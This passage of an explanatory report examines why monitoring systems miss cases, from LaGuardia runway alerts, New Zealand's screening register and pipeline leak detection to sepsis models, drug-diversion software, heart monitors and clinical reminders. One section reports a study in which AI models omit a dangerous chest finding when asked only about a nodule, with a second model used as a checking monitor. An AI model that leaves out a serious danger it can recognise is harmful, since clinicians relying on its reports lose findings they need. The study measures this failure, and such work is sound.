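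ASDE-X also controls red lights on the taxiways, which warn drivers when an aircraft is about to use the runway. These lights depend on the aircraft's movements, not the vehicle's, so the missing transponders did not affect them. They came on while the truck was waiting and went off about three seconds before the collision, as designed. The truck drove past them, and the preliminary report does not say whether its crew noticed them. An organisation needs to check each kind of alert separately, rather than ask only whether ASDE-X "covers" fire trucks, because the same system can warn the driver and fail to warn the controller.

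In April 2026 the Port Authority announced that it would fit transponders to fire trucks and other airfield vehicles at its three main airports. The FAA (2026) then said it was equipping about 1,900 of its own vehicles across the country. Vehicles owned by airlines and other companies are harder to get equipped, because the FAA has only recommended that airports encourage the owners to equip them. For the comparison to be complete, an airport would have to list every vehicle allowed on a runway or taxiway, whoever owns it.

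### Did the controllers rely on an alert?

Nothing made public so far shows that the LaGuardia controllers relied on ASDE-X to warn them. The NTSB's investigation was ongoing in October 2026, according to AVweb's *Business Jet Takes Off Without Clearance At LaGuardia*, and the board had not issued a probable cause. Its preliminary report summarises interviews with firefighters and a flight attendant, but none with the controllers. The timeline provides some indirect evidence.

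| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 23:35:07 | The controller clears the jet to land |
| 23:36:51 | The red lights come on while the truck is stopped about 460 feet from the runway |
| 23:37:04 | The controller clears the truck to cross, with the jet about 130 feet above the ground |
| 23:37:07 | The truck starts to move |
| Just after 23:37:12 | The controller tells the truck to stop |
| 23:37:20 | He tells it to stop again, when it is just over 100 feet from the runway |
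| About 23:37:24 | The jet hits the truck |

The controller tried to stop the truck about ten seconds after clearing it, without any alert, so he was not waiting for one by then. This does not explain why he cleared the truck. The NTSB said it would look into whether he had realised the jet was landing on that runway. The Spokesman-Review's *Communication failures played role in deadly crash at LaGuardia, NTSB says* describes a controller telling another pilot several minutes later, "I messed up." That suggests he recognised a mistake, but not that he had expected ASDE-X to catch it.

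Workload is another possible explanation. The controller was giving instructions on two radio frequencies while his colleague dealt with the emergency. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *LaGuardia firefighter heard ‘stop, stop, stop’ before deadly crash* cites figures showing that delays had pushed flights after 10 p.m. to more than double the number scheduled. The FAA has since moved to fire two other controllers for leaving about an hour early that night, but *FAA Moves To Fire LaGuardia Controllers* (Ryan, 2026) notes that the NTSB has not determined whether their absence played a role. Two controllers was the normal number for that shift. Homendy cautioned against blaming distraction.

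It is also unclear whether an alert would have prevented the collision. Homendy said early in the investigation that this needed more work (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A warning based on the truck's movement could hardly have come before 23:37:07, and the controller was calling for the truck to stop within about eight seconds. To help, an alert would have had to reach him before he realised the danger himself. The truck's crew would still have had to understand his instruction, and one of them remembered hearing "stop stop stop" on the radio without knowing who it was for.

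The Port Authority may have assumed more about the system than the controllers did. After the crash, its chief communications officer said that transponders could add to surveillance systems that "already track ground movements". This could reflect an earlier belief that radar was enough, but a spokesman's statement after a fatal accident is a poor guide to what managers thought before it. However, CBS News' *Deadly LaGuardia Airport crash investigation prompts Port Authority to install transponders* reports that the Port Authority had begun testing transponders at Newark in December 2025. At least some of its staff therefore knew they might be useful. In the same article, Rick Castaldo, a retired FAA engineer who helped install earlier versions of the system, says vehicles without transponders were already a common problem in his time, and blames cost. On this evidence, LaGuardia looks more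 like a known gap that nobody had closed than a case of assumed coverage.

### New Zealand: a rule that left out "inactive" people

New Zealand's cervical screening register shows how many cases a single exclusion can remove. The register is supposed to alert people aged 25 to 69 with a cervix when they are eligible for screening or due for a repeat test or follow-up. Health New Zealand, the national health agency, launched the register in September 2023, when the country replaced smear tests with tests for HPV, the virus that causes nearly all cervical cancers.

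An expert review published in August 2026 found that, by June 2025, more than 800,000 notifications had never been triggered and about 160,000 more had been triggered but not sent. *Cervical screening register went live with 'known issues and missing functionality'* (McBeth, 2026) gives most of the breakdown.

| Reason | Never triggered | Triggered but not sent |
|---|---|---|
| Register treated the person as inactive | 495,000 | 108,000 |
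| Phased launch | | 51,000 |
| Problems with how the register closed cases | 100,000 | |
| Other reasons | 185,000 | |

All the figures are approximate, and the "never triggered" column adds up to about 780,000, slightly less than the review's total. The figures are for notifications, not people, and one person can be due both an invitation and a reminder. Calculating coverage would also require the number of notifications the register should have sent.

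The "inactive" rule, which excluded anyone who had not used health services for three years, accounts for about 603,000 of the missing notifications, or around three fifths. Some rule of this kind may be reasonable, because an old record could belong to someone who has died or moved abroad, but this one also excluded healthy people who had not needed a doctor. They would have had no recent appointment at which a nurse could mention screening, so they were among the people least likely to hear about it in another way.

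To find this gap, Health New Zealand would have to compare the register with a list that includes inactive patients, or with something like the electoral roll, which does not depend on whether people see a doctor. The activity status comes from the National Health Index, the country's database of patients. Comparing the register with only the active people in that index would reveal no problem, because the same rule would have removed the same people from both lists. The electoral roll has gaps too, but they are unlikely to be the same ones.

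The phased launch also left people out. According to the Otago Daily Times, the register sent eligibility and recall notifications only to a first group: people reaching screening age, and Māori or Pacific people who were unscreened or overdue and not enrolled with a family doctor or similar service. Starting with people in greatest need is sensible, but the plan to phase out this arrangement came only in the response to the review, nearly three years after launch. With an end date, someone would have had to reconsider it earlier.

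The new register also lacked some people's screening histories, because Health New Zealand had not fully transferred them from the old one. Staff could have compared the two registers person by person before switching over. The missing histories matter most for people with earlier abnormal results, because the register might not be able to determine their next step. The register also could not automatically identify people who had never been screened or were overdue. Many people interviewed for the review considered this one of its most important missing functions.

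Many staff did not believe the register caught everyone. In Kaitiaki's *Staff tried to raise alarm over cervical screening failings, say nurses* (2026), two nurses write that people working in the system knew about many of the problems and had raised them for several years. Some of the review's interviewees called the register a "working prototype" at launch. However, the review also found that senior decision-makers and the software supplier did not always fully understand the clinical risk, and that the clinical, operational and digital teams had no single process for recording risks. Managers may therefore have believed the register's coverage was better than nurses did. Waatea News' *Cervical Screening Alarm* (2026) describes the register's intended role as a national safety net, a description that could encourage this belief. But nobody has shown that managers dropped another check because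 they trusted the register, so the case meets only part of the test for assumed coverage.

Health New Zealand's Alana Ewe-Snow replied that 13,000 case reviews had so far found no indication that the register's problems had harmed anyone, and that screening rates were higher than ever and had risen across all ethnic groups. This does not show that the missing notifications were harmless. Rates can rise because more people accept the new test, even if inactive people are still not notified. The case reviews are only as reassuring as the way staff chose the cases, because someone the register never contacted may have no test results to review. Cervical cancer also usually takes many years to develop, so harm from an invitation missed in 2024 might not be visible yet.

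### England: COVID-19 cases that fell off a spreadsheet

In England, 15,841 COVID-19 cases did not reach contact tracers on time in the autumn of 2020, although nobody had decided to exclude them. Public Health England (PHE), then the national public health agency, collected positive test results from laboratories and passed them to the tracers, who contacted infected people to find out whom they might have infected. Before passing them on, PHE put results into an old type of Excel file that holds only 65,536 rows. Each result took up several rows, and once a file was full, the remaining results were cut off.

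The losses affected cases from 25 September to 2 October. PHE then discovered the fault and sent the missing cases to the tracers, but for many of them several days had passed. These people had received their test results as normal, so an independent list existed. Comparing the cases the laboratories sent with those the tracers received would have exposed the loss as soon as it began. The published daily case totals would not have helped, because they were missing the same cases.

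The file could fail without being changed, because it worked only while there were few cases. It failed when case numbers were high and contact tracing had the most work to do. Repeating the comparison after each change to a data feed would not have been enough. When a feed can fill up, the organisation needs to count the cases at both ends of every transfer. It can automate the count as long as a person is told of any mismatch.

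In *Does Contact Tracing Work?* (2020), Thiemo Fetzer and Thomas Graeber used the error to estimate how much harm the delay caused. Some areas had, by chance, lost many more cases than others, so they compared what happened next in these areas, taking account of how the epidemic had been developing in each. Areas with more late referrals went on to have more infections and deaths. Fetzer and Graeber conservatively estimated that the delay caused more than 125,000 additional infections and over 1,500 additional deaths across England.

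That is about eight infections for every lost case, which is possible because each person infected can infect others. The estimate depends on the losses being unrelated to other reasons for infections to rise. If the files tended to cut off cases from places where the epidemic was already accelerating, some of the later infections would have happened anyway. Adjusting for earlier trends reduces this problem but can't rule it out.

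Reviewing individual case files could not have produced such an estimate, because a file seldom shows that an earlier call from a tracer would have prevented a particular infection. Health New Zealand could try a similar comparison using its three-year rule. People who last used a health service just under three years ago probably resemble those who last used one just over three years ago, but the rule excluded only the second group. If the first group had noticeably more screening, and eventually fewer advanced cancers, the difference would be a reasonable estimate of the harm caused by the missing notifications.

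## Finding the cases a system receives but cannot detect

A monitor that receives every relevant case will still miss those that look too much like harmless ones. Comparing lists does not reveal these misses, because the missed cases are in the data. An organisation has to find out which kinds of relevant case give only a weak signal, and whether anyone has tested the monitor on them.

### What a cutoff lets through

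Suppose a monitor scores 10,000 cases in a year and raises an alert on any case that scores above a cutoff. One hundred of the 10,000 cases are relevant. Eighty of those are blatant and usually score high, while the other 20 are slight and score only a little above harmless cases. The table shows the results of three possible cutoffs.

| Cutoff | False alarms | Blatant cases caught (of 80) | Slight cases caught (of 20) | Recall |
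|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 990 | 80 | 14 | 94% |
| Middle | 198 | 76 | 4 | 80% |
| High | 20 | 64 | 0 | 64% |

Moving the cutoff from middle to low catches 14 more relevant cases but adds 792 false alarms, or about 57 for each extra case. Moving it from middle to high removes 178 false alarms but misses 16 more relevant cases. The best setting depends on how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm, and on how many false alarms staff can handle before they stop taking alarms seriously.

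At the middle cutoff, the monitor's overall recall is 80%, but it catches 95% of blatant cases and only 20% of slight ones, so the overall figure depends on the mix of cases in the test. If another organisation has 20 blatant cases and 80 slight ones, the same monitor at the same cutoff will catch 19 blatant cases and 16 slight ones, a recall of 35%. The software in the mammography experiment likewise missed far more cancers in one set of cases than in another. A buyer therefore needs a recall figure for each kind of case, and some idea of how common each kind is in its own work.

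Slight cases can also do the most harm. A burst pipe gets attention within hours, but a small leak can run for months.

### Slow leaks in pipelines

Companies that run oil and fuel pipelines look for leaks partly by measuring flow. Slides from the Railroad Commission of Texas, which regulates pipelines in that state, describe simple systems that compare the volume metered into a pipe with the volume metered out. More complex systems, called computational pipeline monitoring (CPM), track many operating conditions at once.

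The two volumes can differ without a leak, because meters are slightly inaccurate and the amount of liquid inside the pipe changes with pressure and temperature. Shaw, Phillips and colleagues (2012), in *Leak Detection Study*, a report for the US pipeline regulator, explain that both uncertainties are a percentage of the flow, so a high-flow pipeline can have a large spill without an alarm. If a pipeline carries 10 million gallons a day and its alarm cutoff is 1% of that flow, a leak of 90,000 gallons a day will not trigger the alarm. Averaging over a longer period reduces random errors, but it does not correct for a meter that always reads slightly high.

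In August 2020, two teenagers riding all-terrain vehicles in Huntersville, North Carolina, found gasoline bubbling up from the ground. It came from a cracked line owned by Colonial Pipeline. According to WFAE's *Colonial Pipeline Reports Huntersville Leak Occurred At Site Of Previous Repair* (2020), the company said that its control system had not registered a drop in pressure and that the line had no computational pipeline monitoring (CPM) because of its age. Colonial at first estimated the spill at 63,000 gallons. *Colonial Pipeline Spill*, from North Carolina's Department of Environmental Quality, now puts it at about 2 million.

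*Giant N.C. spill shows gaps in pipeline safety* (Soraghan, 2021) reports that Colonial's equipment could flag a leak of 3% of flow. On this line, that is 1.8 million gallons a day at full capacity. Soraghan reports that the 2-million-gallon leak lasted for days or weeks. Even if it had lasted only two days, it would have averaged 1 million gallons a day, which is below the cutoff.

In addition to monitoring from its control room, Colonial flew over the route at least once a week, about twice as often as the rules required. A crew had passed two days before the discovery without seeing gasoline or dead plants. Local officials complained that Colonial had led them to believe its control room found the leak, which the company disputes. The case documents a large gap in detection, but there is no evidence that Colonial expected its equipment to catch a leak of this size or dropped a check because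 of such an expectation.

Passers-by often find pipeline leaks before control rooms do. Shaw and colleagues examined 197 releases of oil, fuel and other hazardous liquids along pipeline routes between January 2010 and July 2012 to see who identified each one first.

| First to identify the release | Releases |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 45 |
| Operator's local staff | 38 |
| CPM or control system | 23 |
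| Emergency responders | 14 |
| Air patrols | 10 |
| Control-room staff | 10 |
| Ground patrols | 4 |
| Pressure tests | 2 |
| Others | 8 |
| No entry | 43 |

Control-room staff and their systems together account for 33 releases, or 17%. On lines where the equipment was working at the time, the study found that CPM identified 17 of 86 releases (20%) and SCADA, the general control system, identified 43 of 152 (28%). These counts add up to more than the 23 in the table. The data come from forms that operators filled in, which the researchers did not have the resources to check.

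None of these percentages measures recall, because a release counts under "members of the public" if a passer-by called first, even if an alarm sounded ten minutes later. Two industry bodies raised a related objection in their comments on the draft, writing that the researchers had not examined each incident closely enough to tell whether leak detection would have helped (API/AOPL, 2012). On the other hand, the records omit leaks that nobody has found, as Pipeline Technology Journal's *Rethinking PHMSA Incident Data Through Detection Pathways* points out for gas pipelines. Including them would make the monitors look worse.

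A much smaller leak was discovered in January 2025 in Upper Makefield, Pennsylvania. The regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), found that a Sunoco pipeline had been dripping jet fuel for at least 16 months. The company estimated the loss at 156 barrels, or about 6,550 gallons. Spread evenly over 16 months, that is about 13 gallons a day, far too little for a comparison of flows to detect. Energy Transfer (2025), Sunoco's parent company, truthfully told residents that a CPM system monitored the line for leaks, but this would have been poor evidence that their well water was safe.

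Residents noticed the leak first. PHMSA's *Notice of Proposed Safety Order* (2025) lists four complaints about odours between September 2023 and November 2024. Sunoco sent a technician with a gas detector each time and found nothing. After the first complaint, it also tested soil and well water and dug up 25 feet of pipe. It twice held the line under pressure for four hours to see whether the pressure fell. A leak of 13 gallons a day would have released about two gallons during each test, and Sunoco said the results were within acceptable limits. It found the drip only when it dug at the site of an old repair, after state tests had detected kerosene in a resident's well.

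These findings, which PHMSA describes as preliminary, suggest that repeating a test adds little if the leak is too small for it or the detector is in the wrong place. The gas detector's four negative results were not independent evidence. Shaw and colleagues recommend using at least two methods that work on entirely separate physical principles. Sensors outside the pipe can be far more sensitive than flow comparisons, but operators prefer equipment they already have, partly because digging up an old line is expensive.

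US rules now require nearly all pipelines carrying hazardous liquids to have leak detection. Older lines had until October 2024 to comply. The rule, reproduced as of February 2026 in CustomsMobile's *Leak detection*, requires operators to have an "effective system for detecting leaks" and to evaluate what it can do. Neither this rule nor the one for populated and environmentally sensitive areas, in eCFR's *Pipeline integrity management in high consequence areas*, sets the smallest leak that a system must detect. An operator can therefore comply while its neighbours have no idea what its system would miss. Soraghan's figures give some indication, since leak detection identified only about 7% of more than 4,000 spills recorded from 2010 to early 2021. Those spills probably include some at pump stations and tank sites, where workers are on hand to notice them.

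### Sepsis alerts

A hospital monitor can perform poorly even when it has plenty of data on every patient. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment matters. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, provided hospitals with a model that repeatedly scored each patient's risk of sepsis. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, on data from 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays.

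At a cutoff within the range Epic recommended, the model missed 67% of the sepsis cases. It still raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and about seven in eight of those alerts were false. Lowering the cutoff would have caught more cases but also produced more false alarms. Only 7% of the sepsis patients both triggered an alert and had not received antibiotics promptly, so the model flagged few cases that clinicians were slow to treat.

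Kamran and colleagues studied this overlap further in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), also using Michigan patients. When they used only scores from before clinicians appeared to suspect sepsis, the Epic model did about as well as guessing. The model may have been relying on signs of that suspicion, such as the tests clinicians ordered. Such a monitor can have respectable recall overall and still be of little use for patients whom staff have overlooked.

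Epic released a second version in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own data, so each hospital needs its own test. Studies of some other tools have reported better results. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University found in 2022 that TREWS, a system they had developed, flagged 82% of sepsis cases across five hospitals. Definitions of sepsis differ between studies, so the gap between 33% and 82% partly reflects what each team counted. At the University of California San Diego, deaths among sepsis patients fell after two emergency departments introduced a tool called COMPOSER, but that doesn't show how many cases the tool missed.

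### Fentanyl theft at Erlanger

Hospitals also use software to catch staff who steal drugs. It compares records from electronic medicine cabinets with patients' charts and flags discrepancies. CBS News' *At a Tennessee hospital, a nurse stole fentanyl and AI missed it* describes a case at Erlanger Baroness, a Chattanooga hospital that used a product called Sentri7. A nurse anaesthetist admitted that between March and June 2025 he took fentanyl left over from operations, once or twice a week at first and eventually every day. Colleagues noticed him slurring his words and struggling to stay awake, and he failed a drug test.

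According to a disciplinary order from the Tennessee Board of Nursing, Erlanger audited the nurse's records and found about five instances in which Sentri7 had not flagged missing drugs. The audit also found other inconsistencies between the drugs he had dispensed and the amounts recorded as waste, which the board concluded the software "should have flagged". The board added that Sentri7 was in its "initial learning phase" at the hospital.

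The supplier, Wolters Kluwer, would not discuss the case but said it remained "confident in our software". One of its executives, speaking generally, said that Sentri7 has no learning phase because the company trains it on nine to 12 months of a hospital's past data before use. Terri Vidals, who runs the consultancy Rxpert Solutions, suspected user error, because catching this sort of theft is one of the software's most basic functions. Jacob Smith, a pharmacist responsible for drug security at Johns Hopkins Medicine, said that in his experience such software works less well in operating rooms, where staff dispense and record drugs differently. Erlanger declined to comment, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

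The nurse's own account implies that he took fentanyl dozens of times, but the audit found only about five instances of missing drugs and an unstated number of other inconsistencies. Some of the occasions may have left no discrepancy, because someone who records leftover fentanyl as thrown away and then keeps it may leave two sets of records that agree. Software that compares only those records would then have nothing to flag, however well a hospital had set it up.

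In an earlier test, researchers ran the software on two years of data from ten hospitals, including 22 nurses known to have stolen drugs. It found all 22, in some cases much sooner than people had. The lead researcher worked for the company that then owned the product, but a bigger problem for a buyer is that people had already caught all 22 nurses. A test on known thieves cannot measure recall for undiscovered thefts, which are the ones a hospital most wants the software to find.

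### What suppliers told buyers

Wolters Kluwer's *How AI software enhances 8 critical monitoring practices for drug diversion* (2024) tells hospitals that this type of software monitors "100% of transactions", in contrast to checking random samples. The figure describes the share of transactions the software receives, but a hospital manager could easily read it as the share of thefts it detects. Wolters Kluwer's *Simplify drug diversion monitoring and compliance* also promises detection "across all departments", including anaesthesia, without suggesting that some departments might be harder than others. There is no public record of what Erlanger's managers made of such claims, or of whether they had given up a manual check.

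In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Evolv Technologies of misleading buyers about how well its scanners detect weapons. Many schools use the scanners to check people as they enter, and Evolv had promoted them as able to find weapons while ignoring harmless items. According to the FTC, a student got a seven-inch knife past a scanner in October 2022 and stabbed another student. The school then raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%.

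Evolv had in effect told schools that they could have both few misses and few false alarms, but this school found that it had to choose between them. Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement bars it from making unsupported claims about detection and let some schools cancel their contracts. The FTC's case concerns what Evolv told schools, and does not establish what each school believed or which other precautions it dropped.

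A supplier can also describe its product accurately to a buyer who has not worked out where it will fail. In January 2025 a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot another student dead and then killed himself. The school used Omnilert software to look for guns in its camera footage, but the software raised no alert for his. The school district said he was not close enough to a camera for an accurate reading, while Omnilert said the gun was not visible to the cameras. If the gun was in view but too small to recognise, the software failed to detect it. A better detector would have made no difference if the gun was out of view, because the case never reached the software.

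The gun-detection software raised an alert when armed police arrived, so it was working. A school could learn where such a system fails by having an officer carry a dummy gun through the building, first openly and then under a coat, and marking on a floor plan where the software raises no alert. A gun in a bag does not appear on camera, however well the software detects visible guns.

### AI models that omit what nobody asked for

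AI models that write reports may also leave out a danger they are able to recognise, because their instructions concern something else. Shin's preprint *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models that omit otherwise reportable* (June 2026) tested this with 64 written descriptions of chest scans. Each included a nodule (a lump in the lung) and a second, dangerous finding such as a collapsed lung. Four models received every description with three different instructions.

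When Shin asked for all clinically significant findings, the models reported the dangerous one almost every time. When he asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported the dangerous finding in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. When he told them to report only the nodule, none of them ever reported the dangerous finding, which is unsurprising because the instruction excluded it. The results for the work-up request are more worrying, because a busy doctor might well make that request and it does not exclude other findings.

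Shin then gave 24 of the descriptions to three more advanced models. GPT-5 left out the dangerous finding in every usable answer, although only nine pairs of answers to the work-up request were usable. Gemini 2.5 Pro left it out in more than 90% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in 83% to 96% of cases, even when told to cover only the nodule. More capable models were therefore not reliably safer, and an organisation could not predict one model's result from another's.

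A conventional test that scored only the nodule work-up would not reveal the problem. In the original 64 cases, the two GPT-4o models completed that work-up about nine times in ten, but in about eight cases in ten they also omitted the dangerous finding. Whether these omissions count as misses depends on what the hospital wants the models to catch.

The study has limits. Shin, its only author, built the descriptions from templates, and real scans are messier. A parallel image test used discs and stars pasted onto chest pictures instead of real disease. Two of the tested models, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, also judged the answers, with Shin spot-checking them. GPT-4o was two years old by then. But the design does separate omission from inability, because each model first had to show that it could report the finding in the same description. An organisation can make the same comparison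 on its own system by running each case twice, once with the working instruction and once with an open request, and checking which findings appear only in response to the open request.

Shin also tried a remedy in which a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read each description along with GPT-4o mini's report and looked for serious omissions. It recovered the dangerous finding in all 24 cases. In another 24 cases with no dangerous finding, it raised three false alerts. That rate would produce about 125 false alerts per 1,000 reports on cases with no dangerous finding, though 24 cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

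## Checking that the monitor is running and its alerts arrive

A monitor can receive a case and have the ability to recognise it, but still miss it because the monitor has stopped running or its alert reaches nobody. Staff may not notice for years, since a stopped monitor looks much like one with nothing to report.

### When no alert means no check

Many monitors produce output only when they raise an alert. The absence of an alert can mean that the monitor checked a case and found no problem, or that it never checked.

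In the earlier example, 1% of all cases were relevant, but only 0.21% of those without an alert were. While the monitor is down, the chance that a case is relevant stays at 1%. If it is down a tenth of the time and nobody can tell when, staff can only use the average of about 0.30%, which is less than a third of the true figure during an outage.

A display can include a third state, "not checked", alongside "clear" and "alert". The monitor should show a case as "clear" only if it has recently examined it and found no problem, and as "not checked" if it has not examined it recently. If "clear" is the default, any fault that stops the examination will leave unchecked cases marked "clear".

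*Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes a software team whose monitor lacked this third state. The monitor was a release gate, which runs a set of checks on a new version of a program and blocks the version if it finds a violation. One database was not ready, so every check that used it ended in an error, and the gate recorded those checks as unavailable. Neither of the two checks for false positives ran, and only six of the eight consistency checks did. The gate found no violations among the checks that had produced a result, so it reported a pass. Versions kept passing this way for about two weeks.

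Checks that could not run were accurately recorded as "unavailable", but they had been dropped by the time the gate counted violations, and nothing compared the number of checks that ran with the number that should have. The only outward sign was that the gate finished in 48 seconds because much of its work never happened, and few people investigate a test for finishing early.

The repaired gate calculates the expected number of checks from the list of checks, so nobody has to update a fixed number. It also has a third result, "unable to determine", which blocks a release just as a violation does. The next run failed with the same six checks out of eight. The gate passed again only after the team fixed the gaps. The repair shows whether each check ran, but not whether it would detect a fault. Separate work on the same system found a detector that was triggering by a margin of only 0.000177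 percentage points, which looked the same in the gate's report as a comfortable margin.

This is one author's report on his own anonymised systems, so outsiders can't inspect them. Jeon adds eight similar cases, two of them from public projects, but he was looking for examples and kept no count of the projects where he found none, so his paper doesn't show how common the fault is. The mechanism needs little evidence, because any rule that passes a version with no recorded violations will also pass one that nobody has checked. The team had made a pass the condition for going ahead, which implies they believed the gate had checked what it was supposed to.

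### Heart monitors with a disconnected lead

A "not checked" state is useful only if it lasts as long as the fault. *Melanie Walker* (Brennand, 2025), a coroner's report on the risk of future deaths, describes a patient whose heart monitor raised no alarm when her heart stopped. Walker, 43, arrived at the Royal Bolton Hospital in December 2024 after taking drugs. Staff watched and monitored her until 4 a.m., and she was stable. An emergency with another patient then kept the nurses from watching her directly. At 4.45 a.m. they found her in cardiac arrest. She had suffered an irreversible brain injury and died on 26 December.

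The hospital's investigation explained how its monitors could fall silent:

1. A lead comes off the patient, so the monitor can no longer read the heart.
2. The monitor shows a blue "in op" banner and makes a "bloop" sound, which is not a continuous alarm.
3. A member of staff presses a button to acknowledge the alert, perhaps thinking that it concerns an abnormal reading.
4. The alert does not repeat, even if the lead is still off.
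5. If the patient's heart then stops, the monitor has no reading from which to raise an alarm.

The inquest could not establish exactly why Walker's monitor stayed silent. She had been confused and agitated, and staff had seen her trying to remove the equipment. The evidence suggested that a lead had come off without staff realising, partly because of the monitor's design. The report does not mention anyone pressing the button in her case.

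Brennand wrote that Philips, which makes the monitors, was planning a yellow alert that would sound again if a patient removed a lead unobserved. Until then, he warned, staff at other hospitals could make an "erroneous assumption" that a patient was being properly monitored. This nearly defines assumed coverage, but it is a warning about future patients. In Walker's case, staff did not know that the monitor had lost its reading, so they probably believed it was working. But they were away from her because someone else needed them urgently, and they might have gone whatever they believed.

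*John Follon* (Kynaston, 2024), an earlier report, concerns a 78-year-old man at the University Hospital of Wales in Cardiff who was recovering well from a heart attack four days earlier. At 06:57 on 21 November 2022 a lead came off, and an alarm sounded at the nurses' station. At 07:04 a member of staff silenced it, apparently without going to see him. Someone spoke to him at about 07:30, but the lead stayed off. At 08:45 staff found him in cardiac arrest, and he died at 09:06.

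Follon's monitor reported its own fault, and the alert reached someone but went unanswered. The monitor also missed his cardiac arrest. A hospital that counted only unanswered alerts would record the first failure but overlook the second. Kynaston could not establish when or why Follon's heart had stopped, because nothing had been recording it. She also could not determine whether the lack of monitoring had more than minimally contributed to his death.

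During the day, staff on the ward had to check the patient before silencing an alarm. At night they could silence it first so that patients could sleep, which meant the noise could stop before anyone had dealt with its cause. After Follon's death the hospital made the alarm louder and added a yellow ribbon that stays on the screen until someone reactivates the alarm. Kynaston thought this was not enough. Staff could still silence the alarm without seeing the patient, and because they checked the monitors only twice a shift, the ribbon could go unnoticed for a long time.

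A monitor could instead restart the alarm a few minutes after staff silence it if the lead is still off. This would produce more alarms, and staff on a ward where leads often come off might begin to ignore them.

Kynaston sent her report only to the local health board, two months before Walker died. Brennand sent his to the Health Secretary, NHS England and Philips, so it had a better chance of reaching other hospitals with the same monitors.

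### Clinical alerts that stopped

A monitor can display "not checked" only if it can detect its own fault, which it can't do after a crash. A second system has to detect the crash, so the monitor can send it a regular signal, and the second system can raise an alert if the signal stops. However, the part of the monitor that sends the signal may still work when other parts have failed. Similarly, a light on a smoke alarm may show that the alarm has power without showing that its sensor works. A more informative signal would report how many cases the monitor has recently received and how many alerts it has raised.

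Hospitals have learned the importance of these checks from clinical decision support, the reminders built into electronic health records. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four faults at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. They estimated how many alerts were missing or extra by projecting how many each reminder would normally have produced.

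| Reminder | Estimated effect | Duration | How the fault came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients taking amiodarone | 9,774 alerts missing | More than three years | By chance, during a demonstration |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | 176,708 alerts missing | 850 days | Researchers graphed old alert counts |
| Many reminders, after a software upgrade | 859,182 extra alerts | A few days | Users complained immediately |
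| Drugs such as aspirin for heart patients | 69,592 extra alerts | 19 days | Users complained almost immediately |

Amiodarone, a heart drug, can damage the thyroid, so the hospital wanted everyone who took it to have a yearly thyroid test. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the test reminder. Patients already taking the drug kept the old code and continued to trigger alerts. New patients had the new code, but their reminders were not due until they had taken the drug for a year, so the fault had no effect for the first year. After that, alerts declined slowly as new patients replaced old ones. Comparing each week's alerts with the previous week's would probably not have revealed the fault. The hospital would have had to compare the number of alerts with the number of patients due a test.

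The fault in the lead reminder was much easier to spot, because the alerts dropped to zero. Someone had added conditions about sex and smoking to the rule, apparently by accident, and left their values blank, so no child could meet them. Someone later removed the conditions, again without recording it, and the alerts resumed in 2011. Wright and colleagues found the fault only after the amiodarone discovery led them to graph all 201 active reminders. The manual log showed no changes to the rule since 2006, and the automatic log was faulty, so they had to restore old backup tapes to learn what had happened.

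These figures count alerts rather than patients, and one patient can trigger the same alert many times. Some doctors will also have ordered the tests without a reminder. As with New Zealand's three-year rule, comparing patients who started amiodarone just before and just after the code changed could show whether doctors had been waiting for the reminder.

The same researchers surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee hospital software. Twenty-seven had experienced at least one such malfunction, and 19 had them at least once a year. Users had reported faults at 24 of the organisations, while only six had found any by reviewing how the alerts were performing. The sample was small, and people who had seen a malfunction may have been more likely to reply. None was totally confident that their checks would catch every malfunction before it reached users, and 18 were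 not very confident or not at all confident. Most of these managers therefore did not assume that their safeguards were complete, though the doctors using the reminders may have.

Wright, Ai and colleagues, in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, later collected 68 cases from 14 US sites. In 18 of them, an alert failed to appear when it should have. One organisation had to switch on its flu-vaccination reminder by hand each year, and in two of those years the reminder never appeared because the person responsible was on leave. At another, a connection to an outside service failed for four days. Nobody complained about the missing alerts, but an automated count triggered a warning when it fell from more than 1,000 alerts a day to zero.

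Such counts work best when alerts are frequent. If a working monitor raises about one alert a month, at random, 37% of months will pass without one. Four silent months in a row would be suspicious, because a working monitor has only about a 2% chance of producing them, but by then it could have been down for four months. If a reminder has never worked, there is also no normal count to compare against, and 37 of the 68 reminders had been faulty from the day they went live.

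Later work has looked for ways to find these faults sooner. *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records* compares six statistical methods, all of which detected malfunctions in four decision-support systems. This is encouraging, although the malfunctions were already known. *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm* describes a simpler approach, used with a shingles-vaccination alert. The team logged the number of alerts daily and produced weekly reports so that staff could trace the cause of any unusual change.

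Circle Informatics' *Best practices for preventing CDS malfunctions* (2018) summarises an expert study that recommended 47 practices, but acknowledges that many organisations lack the money and staff to adopt them all. Malfunctions have also kept occurring. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine caused by the way software recorded how patients take a drug, some of which stopped alerts from appearing.

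### Guam: a warning system inhibited around the airport

On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801 hit a hill while approaching Guam's airport. The crash killed 228 of the 254 people on board, according to the FAA's *Boeing 747-300*. The approach controllers' computer had a minimum safe altitude warning, which gives controllers a visual and audible alert when an aircraft is too low or is about to be. It gave no alert for flight 801 because the FAA had inhibited it, deliberately setting the software to withhold alerts.

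| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1990 | The FAA installs the system to cover a radius of 55 nautical miles around the radar |
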